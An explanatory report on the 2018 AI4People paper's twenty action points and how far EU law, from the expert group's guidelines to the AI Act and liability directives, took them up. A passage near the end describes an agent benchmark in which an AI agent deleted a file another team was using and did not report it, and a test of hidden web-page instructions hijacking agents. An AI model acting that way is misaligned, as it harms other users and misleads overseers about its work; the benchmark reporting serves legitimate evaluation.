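# AI4People's twenty action points for a good AI society

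## The 2018 paper, its twenty recommendations and their route into EU policy

AI4People is a European initiative on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Atomium, a Brussels institute for science, media and democracy, launched it in February 2018, when the EU had no law written specifically for AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, chaired its scientific committee of twelve. Most members came from universities and public research centres, but Francesca Rossi worked at IBM Research, Monica Beltrametti at the internet company Naver, and Patrice Chazerand at DigitalEurope, a trade association to which most large technology firms belong. The committee published its findings in the journal *Minds and Machines* in November 2018. The paper, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), sets out five ethical principles and twenty numbered recommendations, called action points,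 for building a "Good AI Society" in Europe.

Four of the principles come from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (people keep the power to decide, including what to hand over to a machine) and justice (share the benefits and avoid discrimination). The committee compared these with 47 principles from six earlier documents on AI and concluded that a fifth was needed, which it named explicability. This combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who answers for it?).

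The committee also held that misuse and careless overuse of AI do direct harm, while underuse deprives people of its benefits. It listed heavy-handed regulation, too little investment, and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops as likely causes of underuse. Both concerns shaped the recommendations, which therefore include audits and an oversight agency as well as subsidies and test zones with lighter rules.

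### The twenty points

The committee sorted its points by verb. All six "incentivise" points concern money.

| Point | Verb | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess | Whether existing institutions, such as civil courts, can put right the harm AI systems do |
| 2 | Assess | Which tasks and decisions people should not delegate to AI, with the public taking part |
| 3 | Assess | Whether current regulation has enough grounding in ethics to keep pace with technology |
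| 4 | Develop | A framework for explaining AI decisions of social significance to individuals |
| 5 | Develop | Legal procedures and court IT for scrutinising algorithmic decisions |
| 6 | Develop | Audits to find unwanted effects such as unfair bias, and a solidarity mechanism for severe risks |
| 7 | Develop | A redress process, possibly with an ombudsperson, a complaints route and compulsory insurance |
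| 8 | Develop | Agreed metrics of trustworthiness, so that users can compare AI products |
| 9 | Develop | A new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI, with monitoring after release |
| 10 | Develop | A European observatory to follow developments, host debate and issue guidelines |
| 11 | Develop | Legal instruments and contract templates for work alongside machines, possibly with an adjustment fund |
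| 12 | Incentivise | AI that is socially preferable and environmentally friendly |
| 13 | Incentivise | A sustained and coherent European research effort |
| 14 | Incentivise | Cooperation and debate across disciplines and sectors |
| 15 | Incentivise | Ethical, legal and social considerations in AI research, and regular reviews of legislation |
| 16 | Incentivise | Special zones with lighter rules for testing AI |
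| 17 | Incentivise | Research on public opinion about AI, and structured public consultation |
| 18 | Support | Codes of conduct for data and AI professions, with certification and trust labels |
| 19 | Support | The capacity of company boards to answer for the ethics of their AI |
| 20 | Support | School and university curricula, staff training and public awareness |

Nine of the twenty points refer to one another, and the references give a rough order of work. Point 1 is a survey of what courts and other institutions can already do for people whom AI has harmed, and point 7 calls for new institutions only if the survey finds a gap. Point 7 and point 5, on scrutiny in court, both depend on point 4, on explanations, because neither a complaints office nor a judge can do much with a decision that nobody can explain. A failure on point 4 would therefore damage everything the committee proposed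 for people with a grievance. The metrics of point 8 could develop into a certification scheme, which the agency of point 9 might run, and the organisation responsible for the metrics could help with the professional codes of point 18. Point 2, on the tasks that should stay with people, is linked to the opinion research and consultations of point 17. The remaining eleven points stand alone, so a failure to create the observatory of point 10, for example, would not affect the rest of the list.

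The list gives no costs, deadlines or order of priority, and Floridi and colleagues rarely say who should act. They note that national or European policymakers could carry out some points directly and play an enabling role in others, but they don't say which points are which. They also use verbs like "support" without defining how much support is enough. A government could endorse all twenty points without committing itself to anything specific, and anyone who checks the list eight years later has to decide what would count as carrying them out.

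AI4People took up part of this problem a year later in its 2019 report *On Good AI Governance*. The initiative, now called the AI4People Institute, describes the report as an application of the 2018 principles that also set priorities. The report contains 14 priority actions, a model of governance and a "regulatory toolbox" for governments and businesses. Its subject is closest to point 3, on whether regulation is fit for the technology.

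### Uptake and influence

Each point can be judged on uptake and influence. Uptake means that a law, body or programme now exists that does what the point describes, whoever caused it. Influence means there is evidence that the paper or its authors helped create that law, body or programme.

An EU text may resemble the AI4People paper because both drew on the same earlier source, so resemblance alone is poor evidence of influence. One of the six documents the AI4People committee used was a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The Commission was also advised by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of outside experts that sat from 2018 to 2020. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*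 that the same statement was the group's first theoretical input.

The AI4People Institute says that the High-Level Expert Group "fully adopted" the 2018 framework, and that the process that led to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, began with AI4People. Atomium-EISMD says the Commission created the expert group on AI4People's advice.

The dates do not fit this account well. The Commission called for applications on 9 March 2018 and appointed 52 experts that June (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018), five months before the paper came out. AI4People had existed for only a few weeks by March, though any private advice it gave would have left no public record. But in its announcement, the Commission gives only its own AI strategy of April 2018 as the reason for the group, and Smuha traces that strategy to an invitation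 from the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government.

AI4People has a much better case for having influenced the principles. Cowls and Floridi (2018), in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, had written up five principles by 19 June and posted them online in July, so the expert group could have read them almost from its first meeting. The group evidently read the final paper, and its own footnotes are direct evidence of influence. In the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, three weeks after the paper, the experts adopted all five principles and credited the AI4People project with proposing and justifying them. They cited the paper again for the word "explicability", and once more for the idea that "environmentally friendly" is a stricter standard for a technology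 than "sustainable", a distinction that comes from point 12.

The final guidelines are another matter. The group presented them on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). They contain four principles:

| AI4People, November 2018 | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
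|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | Dropped |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Justice | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability | Explicability |

Smuha counts beneficence among the most controversial subjects the group discussed, and observes that opinions on it often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The final guidelines still cited the paper. *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, the University of Oxford's account of the effects of Floridi's research for a national assessment of British universities, offers two pages of those guidelines as its evidence on EU policy. That evidence is a citation, although the university had every reason to present the strongest proof available.

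"Fully adopted" therefore fairly describes how the draft treated the five principles, but it overstates how far the final text adopted them. It does not apply to the twenty points at all. The guidelines address people who build and use AI systems, and the group kept its advice to governments for a separate document.

### Who sat on the expert group

The paper may also have influenced the group through shared members. Four of its thirteen authors appear on the group's membership list: Floridi, Rossi, the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. DigitalEurope also had a seat, held by its director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, rather than by Chazerand. The group had about fifty members and adopted its documents by consensus, so the four could not impose their framework, but they were well placed to propose it.

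Critics objected to industry's large share of the group's membership. Published head counts differ, partly because some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022), dated 17 January 2022, gives a final membership of 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public authorities. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 26 business representatives among 56 members, a total that probably includes people who had left. The business share is 46 per cent in both counts. The article also cites internal documents showing that the Commission had originally planned for more members from civil society and fewer from companies.

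Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics and so needed companies of different sizes and sectors. His answer is reasonable for the investment advice but less convincing for the ethics guidelines, where some members blamed industry for the loss of proposed "red lines".

Journalists also examined Floridi's own funding. The New Statesman (2019) reported that Google and its sister company DeepMind supported research on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he worked. EUobserver added that Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab he headed, and that he had declared money from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles published while he was on the expert group. It also reported that in 2019 he joined an advisory council that Google cancelled a week after announcing it. Floridi answered that he did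 all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, described to the same journalists a version of the worry that Floridi's answer does not address. Money can have an influence without changing anyone's mind, Abdalla said, because academics critical of the large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies pay for. Views friendly to the companies then become over-represented among the experts governments consult. This applies to AI4People as much as to its chair, because Atomium-EISMD names Google, Meta, Microsoft and Audi among the founding members that supported it at the start. Floridi and colleagues thanked the project's partners for feedback in their acknowledgements but did not name the companies.

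The twenty points do not obviously read like the work of a committee captured by its sponsors. Compulsory insurance, public audits and an agency modelled on the European medicines regulator would all have cost the sponsors money, although professional self-regulation and test zones with lighter rules would have suited them. None of the points proposes a fine or any other penalty for companies, which may be stronger evidence of the sponsors' influence.

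### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The group's 33 policy and investment recommendations to governments followed on 26 June 2019, and they overlap with the twenty points. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that the experts wanted risk-based governance and a comprehensive mapping of the EU laws that bear on AI, which is close to what point 3 describes. Smuha reports that they also urged the EU to consider binding rules for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Developers would have to make such systems traceable and auditable, and someone would have to check them before use. Mandatory auditability resembles point 6, and checks before use resemble the role of the agency in point 9, though they would not require a new agency. Some carry-over is likely, since four of the paper's authors were in the group.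 But these proposals were common in 2019, and they were not credited in the way the draft guidelines credited the five principles.

The Commission's next steps drew on the guidelines more than on anything AI4People had written itself. From their four principles the experts had derived seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
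- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The European Commission describes these requirements as a guide for its legislation, and lists its February 2020 White Paper on AI among the initiatives that used the group's recommendations. In the White Paper, the Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. It formally proposed a law in April 2021.

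The Commission dropped more of the original framework when it drafted the law. EUobserver found that the proposal used only five of the seven requirements, and quoted a footnote in which the Commission called environmental and social wellbeing "too vague for a legal act". The expert group had already dropped the principle of beneficence, which consisted of wellbeing and care for the planet, in 2019. The final law mentions all seven requirements, but as non-binding principles in its preamble.

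AI4People's influence on the AI Act can thus be traced through the expert group's vocabulary, but that does not make AI4People its origin. The Commission's strategy of April 2018 already included an "appropriate ethical and legal framework" as one of its three pillars. The decision to legislate was also political. Smuha notes that Ursula von der Leyen, before becoming Commission president, promised a law on AI within her first 100 days in office.

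The first half of point 3, a check on whether existing law was adequate, was clearly taken up. The Commission reviewed its rules and then wrote a new law. The point's influence is doubtful, though, because the Commission had announced that review seven months before the committee recommended it. The second half suggested that legislators might adopt key principles to cover urgent or unforeseen problems. The EU mostly regulated by category of use instead. When chatbots such as ChatGPT spread in late 2022, the bill had no chapter for the models behind them, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations.

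The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices and imposes detailed duties on high-risk AI systems, which are those built into certain regulated products or used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring. For some other systems it requires only disclosure, such as telling people when they are talking to a machine. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have their own chapter, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

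These rules apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, these high-risk duties, which have the most bearing on the twenty points, are law, but companies do not yet have to comply with them.

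## Redress for harm: courts, explanations, complaints and insurance

Points 1, 4, 5 and 7, along with the "solidarity mechanism" in point 6, concern people whom an AI system has already harmed. Floridi and colleagues wanted the redress process in point 7 to cover "harms inflicted, costs incurred, or other grievances", so it would serve people who lost money or suffered discrimination as well as those injured by a robot. Since 2018 the EU has done far more for people with physical injuries than for those with financial losses.

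### Who should pay

Point 1 is to assess whether civil courts and other institutions can provide redress for harm, including whether there are "majority-agreed foundations for liability" from the design stage onwards. The committee did not explain whose majority it meant, but it suggested starting from a Roman law rule, *cuius commoda eius et incommoda*, which means that whoever gets the advantage of a thing must also bear its disadvantages.

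Taken literally, this means that a company profiting from a delivery robot pays when the robot knocks someone over, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability. Under ordinary fault-based rules, the victim has to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the harmful behaviour emerged from training and no engineer chose it. The Roman rule is less helpful when several companies profit. A credit agency, the developer of its scoring model and the bank that buys the scores all gain from the same credit score, and the rule does not set each company's share of the compensation.

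The Commission was already carrying out much of this test. In May 2018, six months before the paper appeared, it asked a group of experts to study how liability law applied to new technologies. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019) lists Ugo Pagallo, a Turin law professor and one of the paper's authors, among the fifteen members of the relevant panel. The group's November 2019 report concluded that national law gave victims basic protection, but that the characteristics of the new technologies could make compensation hard to obtain. Point 1 therefore has clear uptake. Pagallo may have brought some of the paper's thinking into the group, but his presence as one of fifteen members is weak evidence that the paper influenced its work.

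The European Parliament came closest to the Roman rule. In October 2020 it voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution asking the Commission for a regulation on claims against the operators of AI systems. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry liability insurance.

The Commission chose a milder approach. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept national fault rules and made them easier to use. According to the European Parliament's page tracking the bill, *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. Once claimants had established fault and met certain other conditions, courts would also have applied a "presumption of causality", accepting a causal link unless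 the defendant disproved it. The proposal left the question of compulsory insurance to a later review.

Parliament's internal market committee called even this premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. It explained that no agreement was foreseeable, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), and said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach.

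Cristina Frattone argued in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive hurt victims more than businesses. Even under the directive, companies would have faced 27 different bodies of liability law, because it changed only procedure. Victims lost help with evidence that many of them needed. She also pointed out a serious gap in the proposal. Its preamble suggested that the directive would not apply where an AI system merely advised a person who made the final decision, although people often follow such advice without checking it.

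### The new product liability rules

The Commission had proposed a companion law at the same time, and that one passed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It explicitly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or machine learning under their control.

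One defence allows a manufacturer to escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence, but it could matter a great deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises their own developers.

The directive also meets part of point 5, which would let courts scrutinise algorithmic decisions. Floridi and colleagues suggested borrowing from intellectual property cases, where judges can order companies to disclose commercially sensitive information. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The judge can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents and hearings, and can require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

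The committee suggested zero-knowledge proofs for cases where disclosure would be dangerous, such as those involving national security. These are mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank could use one to prove that it had applied the same scoring model to every applicant while keeping the model secret. The proof could show that the model was fair only if someone had first defined "fair" as a precise mathematical condition. The directive does not use zero-knowledge proofs or address court IT, which the committee also recommended improving in point 5.

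It does go beyond point 5 in helping claimants with the burden of proof. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify. The company can rebut these presumptions.

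For some time, the presumption for broken safety rules will help claimants less than it appears to. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would be obvious rules to cite, but until they apply, claimants have to find a breach of some other safety law.

The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until the same day to write it into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so victims in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply invoke the new presumptions against a manufacturer.

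The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. This is the law's largest limit for the purposes of point 7, because these are the typical harms of AI systems that make decisions about people.

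### Insurance and the solidarity mechanism

The most specific proposal in point 7 is compulsory liability insurance for certain classes of AI product. The committee expected insurance prices to make products safer. Suppose a household robot injures one user in 10,000 each year and the average claim is €50,000. The insurer can expect to pay out €5 a year per robot, and will charge a little more than that. If a rival robot injures one user in 1,000, the expected payout is €50. Its maker pays a higher premium and has to raise the price or accept a smaller profit, so it has a financial reason to make the robot safer. If it raises the price, even buyers who know nothing about robot safety have a reason to choose the safer robot.

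For this to work, insurers need claims records, but AI products change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide. Insurers also need a way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, or every maker will pay the same premium. They must be able to survive a bad year, too. Car crashes mostly happen independently, but when thousands of businesses use the same model, one faulty update can produce thousands of claims at once. Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so a harm for which nobody is liable doesn't affect the premium. A credit-scoring company, for example, would have little reason to reduce wrongful refusals if the people refused had no claim against it.

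Insurers in 2025 and 2026 were both pricing AI risks and excluding them. In 2025 Armilla, a specialist insurance firm, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than when the insurer assessed them. This is close to the committee's idea of a premium that reflects reliability. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. A legal duty to insure would be hard to impose if many insurers refused to provide cover.

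EU law has no general requirement to insure AI systems. Compulsory motor insurance covers self-driving cars, but it already did before the paper was published. The Product Liability Directive only requires the Commission to examine the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the law, by December 2030.

The solidarity mechanism in point 6 has made even less progress, partly because the committee hardly described it. It was meant to deal with "severe risks in AI-intensive sectors", perhaps in cooperation with insurers, which suggests a common fund for losses too large for one company. The 2019 liability experts discussed compensation funds, but *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment of their work, criticised its limited treatment of both funds and compulsory insurance. Parliament's 2020 resolution rejected an EU compensation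 scheme paid for with public money. The Product Liability Directive lets member states set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Such funds would help only victims of defective products.

### The right to an explanation

Under point 4, a person affected by a socially significant decision could obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". The committee expected that each industry would need its own framework, written with help from professional associations.

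The philosopher Scott Robbins objected to the principle of explicability in 2019, in the journal that had published the paper. He argued that the need for an explanation depends on the particular decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Refusing someone a loan, for example, requires an explanation. Requiring all AI systems to be explicable would rule out useful but opaque systems in settings where nobody needs a reason.

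He added that an explanation is meant to let a person check that the decision rested on acceptable considerations, but that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The first objection largely does not apply to Point 4, which covers only systems that make socially significant decisions and gives the explanation to the individual concerned. The best reply to the catch is that recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones and weighting them correctly. A lender may know that ethnic origin must not affect a score but not know how much weight to give to income, debts and missed payments. Machine learning can estimate those weights, and an explanation can then reveal that the model has used postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. This reply works only if the explanation accurately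 reflects how the model works, which is hard to guarantee for the most complex systems.

A version of this right already existed in EU law when the committee wrote. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what that phrase means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

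The court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A mathematical formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company can do that even for an opaque model, by rerunning it with a different income or address. The ruling therefore weakens the claim that a right to explanation rules out machine learning. If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling is close to what points 4 and 5 describe, but it rests on a law adopted two years before the paper.

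Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that made a decision using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

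The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article falls under the general application date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

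### Complaints

Point 7 also suggested an AI ombudsperson to ensure that allegedly unfair uses of AI were audited, and a guided complaint process as simple as a freedom of information request. The AI Act does not create this role, and the nearest equivalents are existing bodies with wider duties. Ireland, for example, has included its general Ombudsman and its Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman among the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act.

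Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This right has applied since 2 August 2026. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 gives complainants no right to a remedy. By contrast, a public body must answer the person who makes a freedom of information request.

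Some people may also have had nowhere to send a complaint. Several governments had yet to appoint their authorities in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Collective action may prove more useful. Consumer organisations have been able to bring representative actions under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an individual need not bear the cost of a case alone.

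### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a €5,000 loan because an automated score falls just below the bank's threshold. The applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and pays €600 more in interest. They suspect the score was wrong.

| The applicant wants | Points 4, 5 and 7 would have offered | The law in December 2026 offers |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | A factual, direct and clear explanation | An explanation of how the score used their data, under the GDPR |
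| A second look | A process to remedy the grievance | Human review of a fully automated decision, under the GDPR |
| Scrutiny of the model | Disclosure in court, or an audit through the ombudsperson | Examination by a court or data protection authority, which may keep trade secrets from the applicant |
| The €600 | Compensation, possibly backed by compulsory insurance | Damages only if they can prove a breach of the GDPR, discrimination law or another national rule |

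The applicant is in a fairly strong position on the first two rows. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The directive is the kind of industry-specific framework that point 4 recommended.

The €600 is much harder to recover. It is a purely economic loss, so the Product Liability Directive does not cover it. The applicant could claim under the GDPR if the agency had used inaccurate data, for example, but a score can be unreasonable without being unlawful. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped the applicant obtain evidence and prove causation, though only if national law already recognised the loss.

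The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score counts as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer makes the final decision and genuinely weighs other information, the case may fall outside that rule. Article 86 of the AI Act would then matter more, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. But when the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, the Act will exempt systems that private companies already use, unless their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old scoring system could therefore argue that it never owes its customers an explanation under Article 86.

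## Audits, trust ratings, an EU agency and an observatory

Points 8, 9 and 10, and the half of point 6 on audits, were meant to find problems in AI systems before people were harmed and needed redress. They called for audits, ratings that buyers could compare, an EU agency to supervise companies and an observatory to monitor the technology. The EU now has some audits, a supervisor and several attempts at an observatory, but no public ratings. Companies also do more of the checking themselves than the committee's wording suggests.

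### Audits

Floridi and colleagues wanted audits to find "unwanted consequences, such as unfair bias". They did not specify who would carry out the audits or how often, or whether anyone would publish the results.

They also did not define unfair bias, and two competent auditors can disagree about what counts. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay it. A perfect scoring system approves exactly those people. An auditor who compares approval rates finds a gap of 20 percentage points, while one who compares mistakes finds no bias, because the system refused nobody who would have repaid.

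The AI Act sets no numerical limit on bias either. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to act on what they find. Looking for bias also requires sensitive data, since a company cannot compare results by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, extended an existing permission to use such data, where strictly necessary, for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now also covers businesses that use high-risk systems and developers of other AI.

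Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the checking depends on the type of system:

- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may do it alone if it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards. Otherwise an outside body must.
- For the other listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does it alone.
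- For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the check forms part of the product's ordinary safety assessment, which often involves an outside body.

The Act's outside checks largely cover the wrong systems for the purposes of point 6. Unfair bias is the most obvious worry in hiring and credit scoring, where providers assess their own systems. In the Act's preamble, the legislators explain that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety and that these risks are different, so outside assessment should be limited at first. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but the Act sets no date for expanding outside assessment.

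National authorities can still inspect a system after it goes on sale. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request its documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for technical tests. From December 2027, some organisations, including public bodies and lenders, will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This too is a self-assessment, but the organisation must send the results to the authority. The Commission was collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

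The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The company must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

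A familiar weakness of these audits is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, but they are still far closer to point 6 than anything the AI Act requires for most high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, the examination of an AI system that is part of a very large platform starts from the platform's existing risk assessments and audits. An AI feature in a large social network may therefore face a yearly outside audit that software used to reject job applicants does not.

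### Metrics, certificates and labels

Point 8 proposed that a new or existing organisation develop agreed metrics of trustworthiness. These would feed a public "trust comparison index" covering all AI products on the market, so that buyers could see a product's trustworthiness as well as its price. The committee suggested the web address IwantgreatAI.org. The index might later grow into a certification scheme. Point 18 proposed trust labels attached to codes of conduct for AI professionals, in the hope that customers would learn to demand ethical AI.

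A trust index for AI products would work roughly like the EU's energy labels. Those labels succeed partly because laboratories can measure one quantity, electricity use, the same way for every fridge. But an AI product may protect privacy well and still make biased decisions, so an index has to weigh privacy against fairness, and people will disagree about the weights.

The closest official work is on harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline and later ones, and had published only one standard by October 2026. The European Union cited the delay as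 one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay also affects who checks biometric systems, because providers cannot assess their own systems until the standards exist.

Even a complete set of standards would not produce the index in point 8, because most of these standards describe how a company should test and manage a system and don't rank products. Providers of high-risk systems will have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. That is some help to a hospital or bank choosing between products, but a patient or loan applicant will rarely see the instructions.

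In its February 2020 White Paper, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for companies outside the high-risk category. Companies could display it if they agreed to meet the high-risk requirements or similar ones, which would then bind them. When the Commission prepared the law a year later, it considered a voluntary label but chose binding rules for high-risk systems instead. Other companies can adopt voluntary codes of conduct. High-risk systems will carry the CE mark, but it only declares that a product complies with the law, so it doesn't help buyers choose between compliant products.

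In 2020 a group led by two private organisations, the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, designed an AI label modelled on the energy label, with grades for qualities such as transparency and privacy. The label closely matches point 8, but no law requires companies to use it.

A more recent example is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free website that the American AI security company launched in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

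Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Small differences among the lowest rates therefore mean little, but a difference between 4 and 50 per cent is meaningful.

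The tracker has several of the features proposed in point 8. It applies the same tests to competing products, publishes the results and covers bias. But point 8 calls for agreed metrics, and one company chose the tracker's. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which is sensible but makes the results hard for outsiders to check. The tracker covers leading AI models, so a business choosing software to screen job applicants will not find that software there.

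There is no overall score either, which may be an advantage. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. A single index would have hidden that. The funding is more of a concern. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The independent organisation in point 8 was meant to avoid this kind of doubt, although the committee did not explain who would fund its work.

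### An agency like the medicines regulator

Point 9 called for a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products scientifically, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency. The EU instead has the AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own administration in January 2024. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for something closer to point 9, an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but it gave this up in the final negotiations.

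| | European Medicines Agency | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | A separate EU agency with its own management board | Part of the Commission |
| Approval before sale | Evaluates many new medicines, which the Commission then authorises | None for general-purpose AI models; the Commission is to check some high-risk systems |
| Staff | About 900 in total, plus experts from national regulators | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
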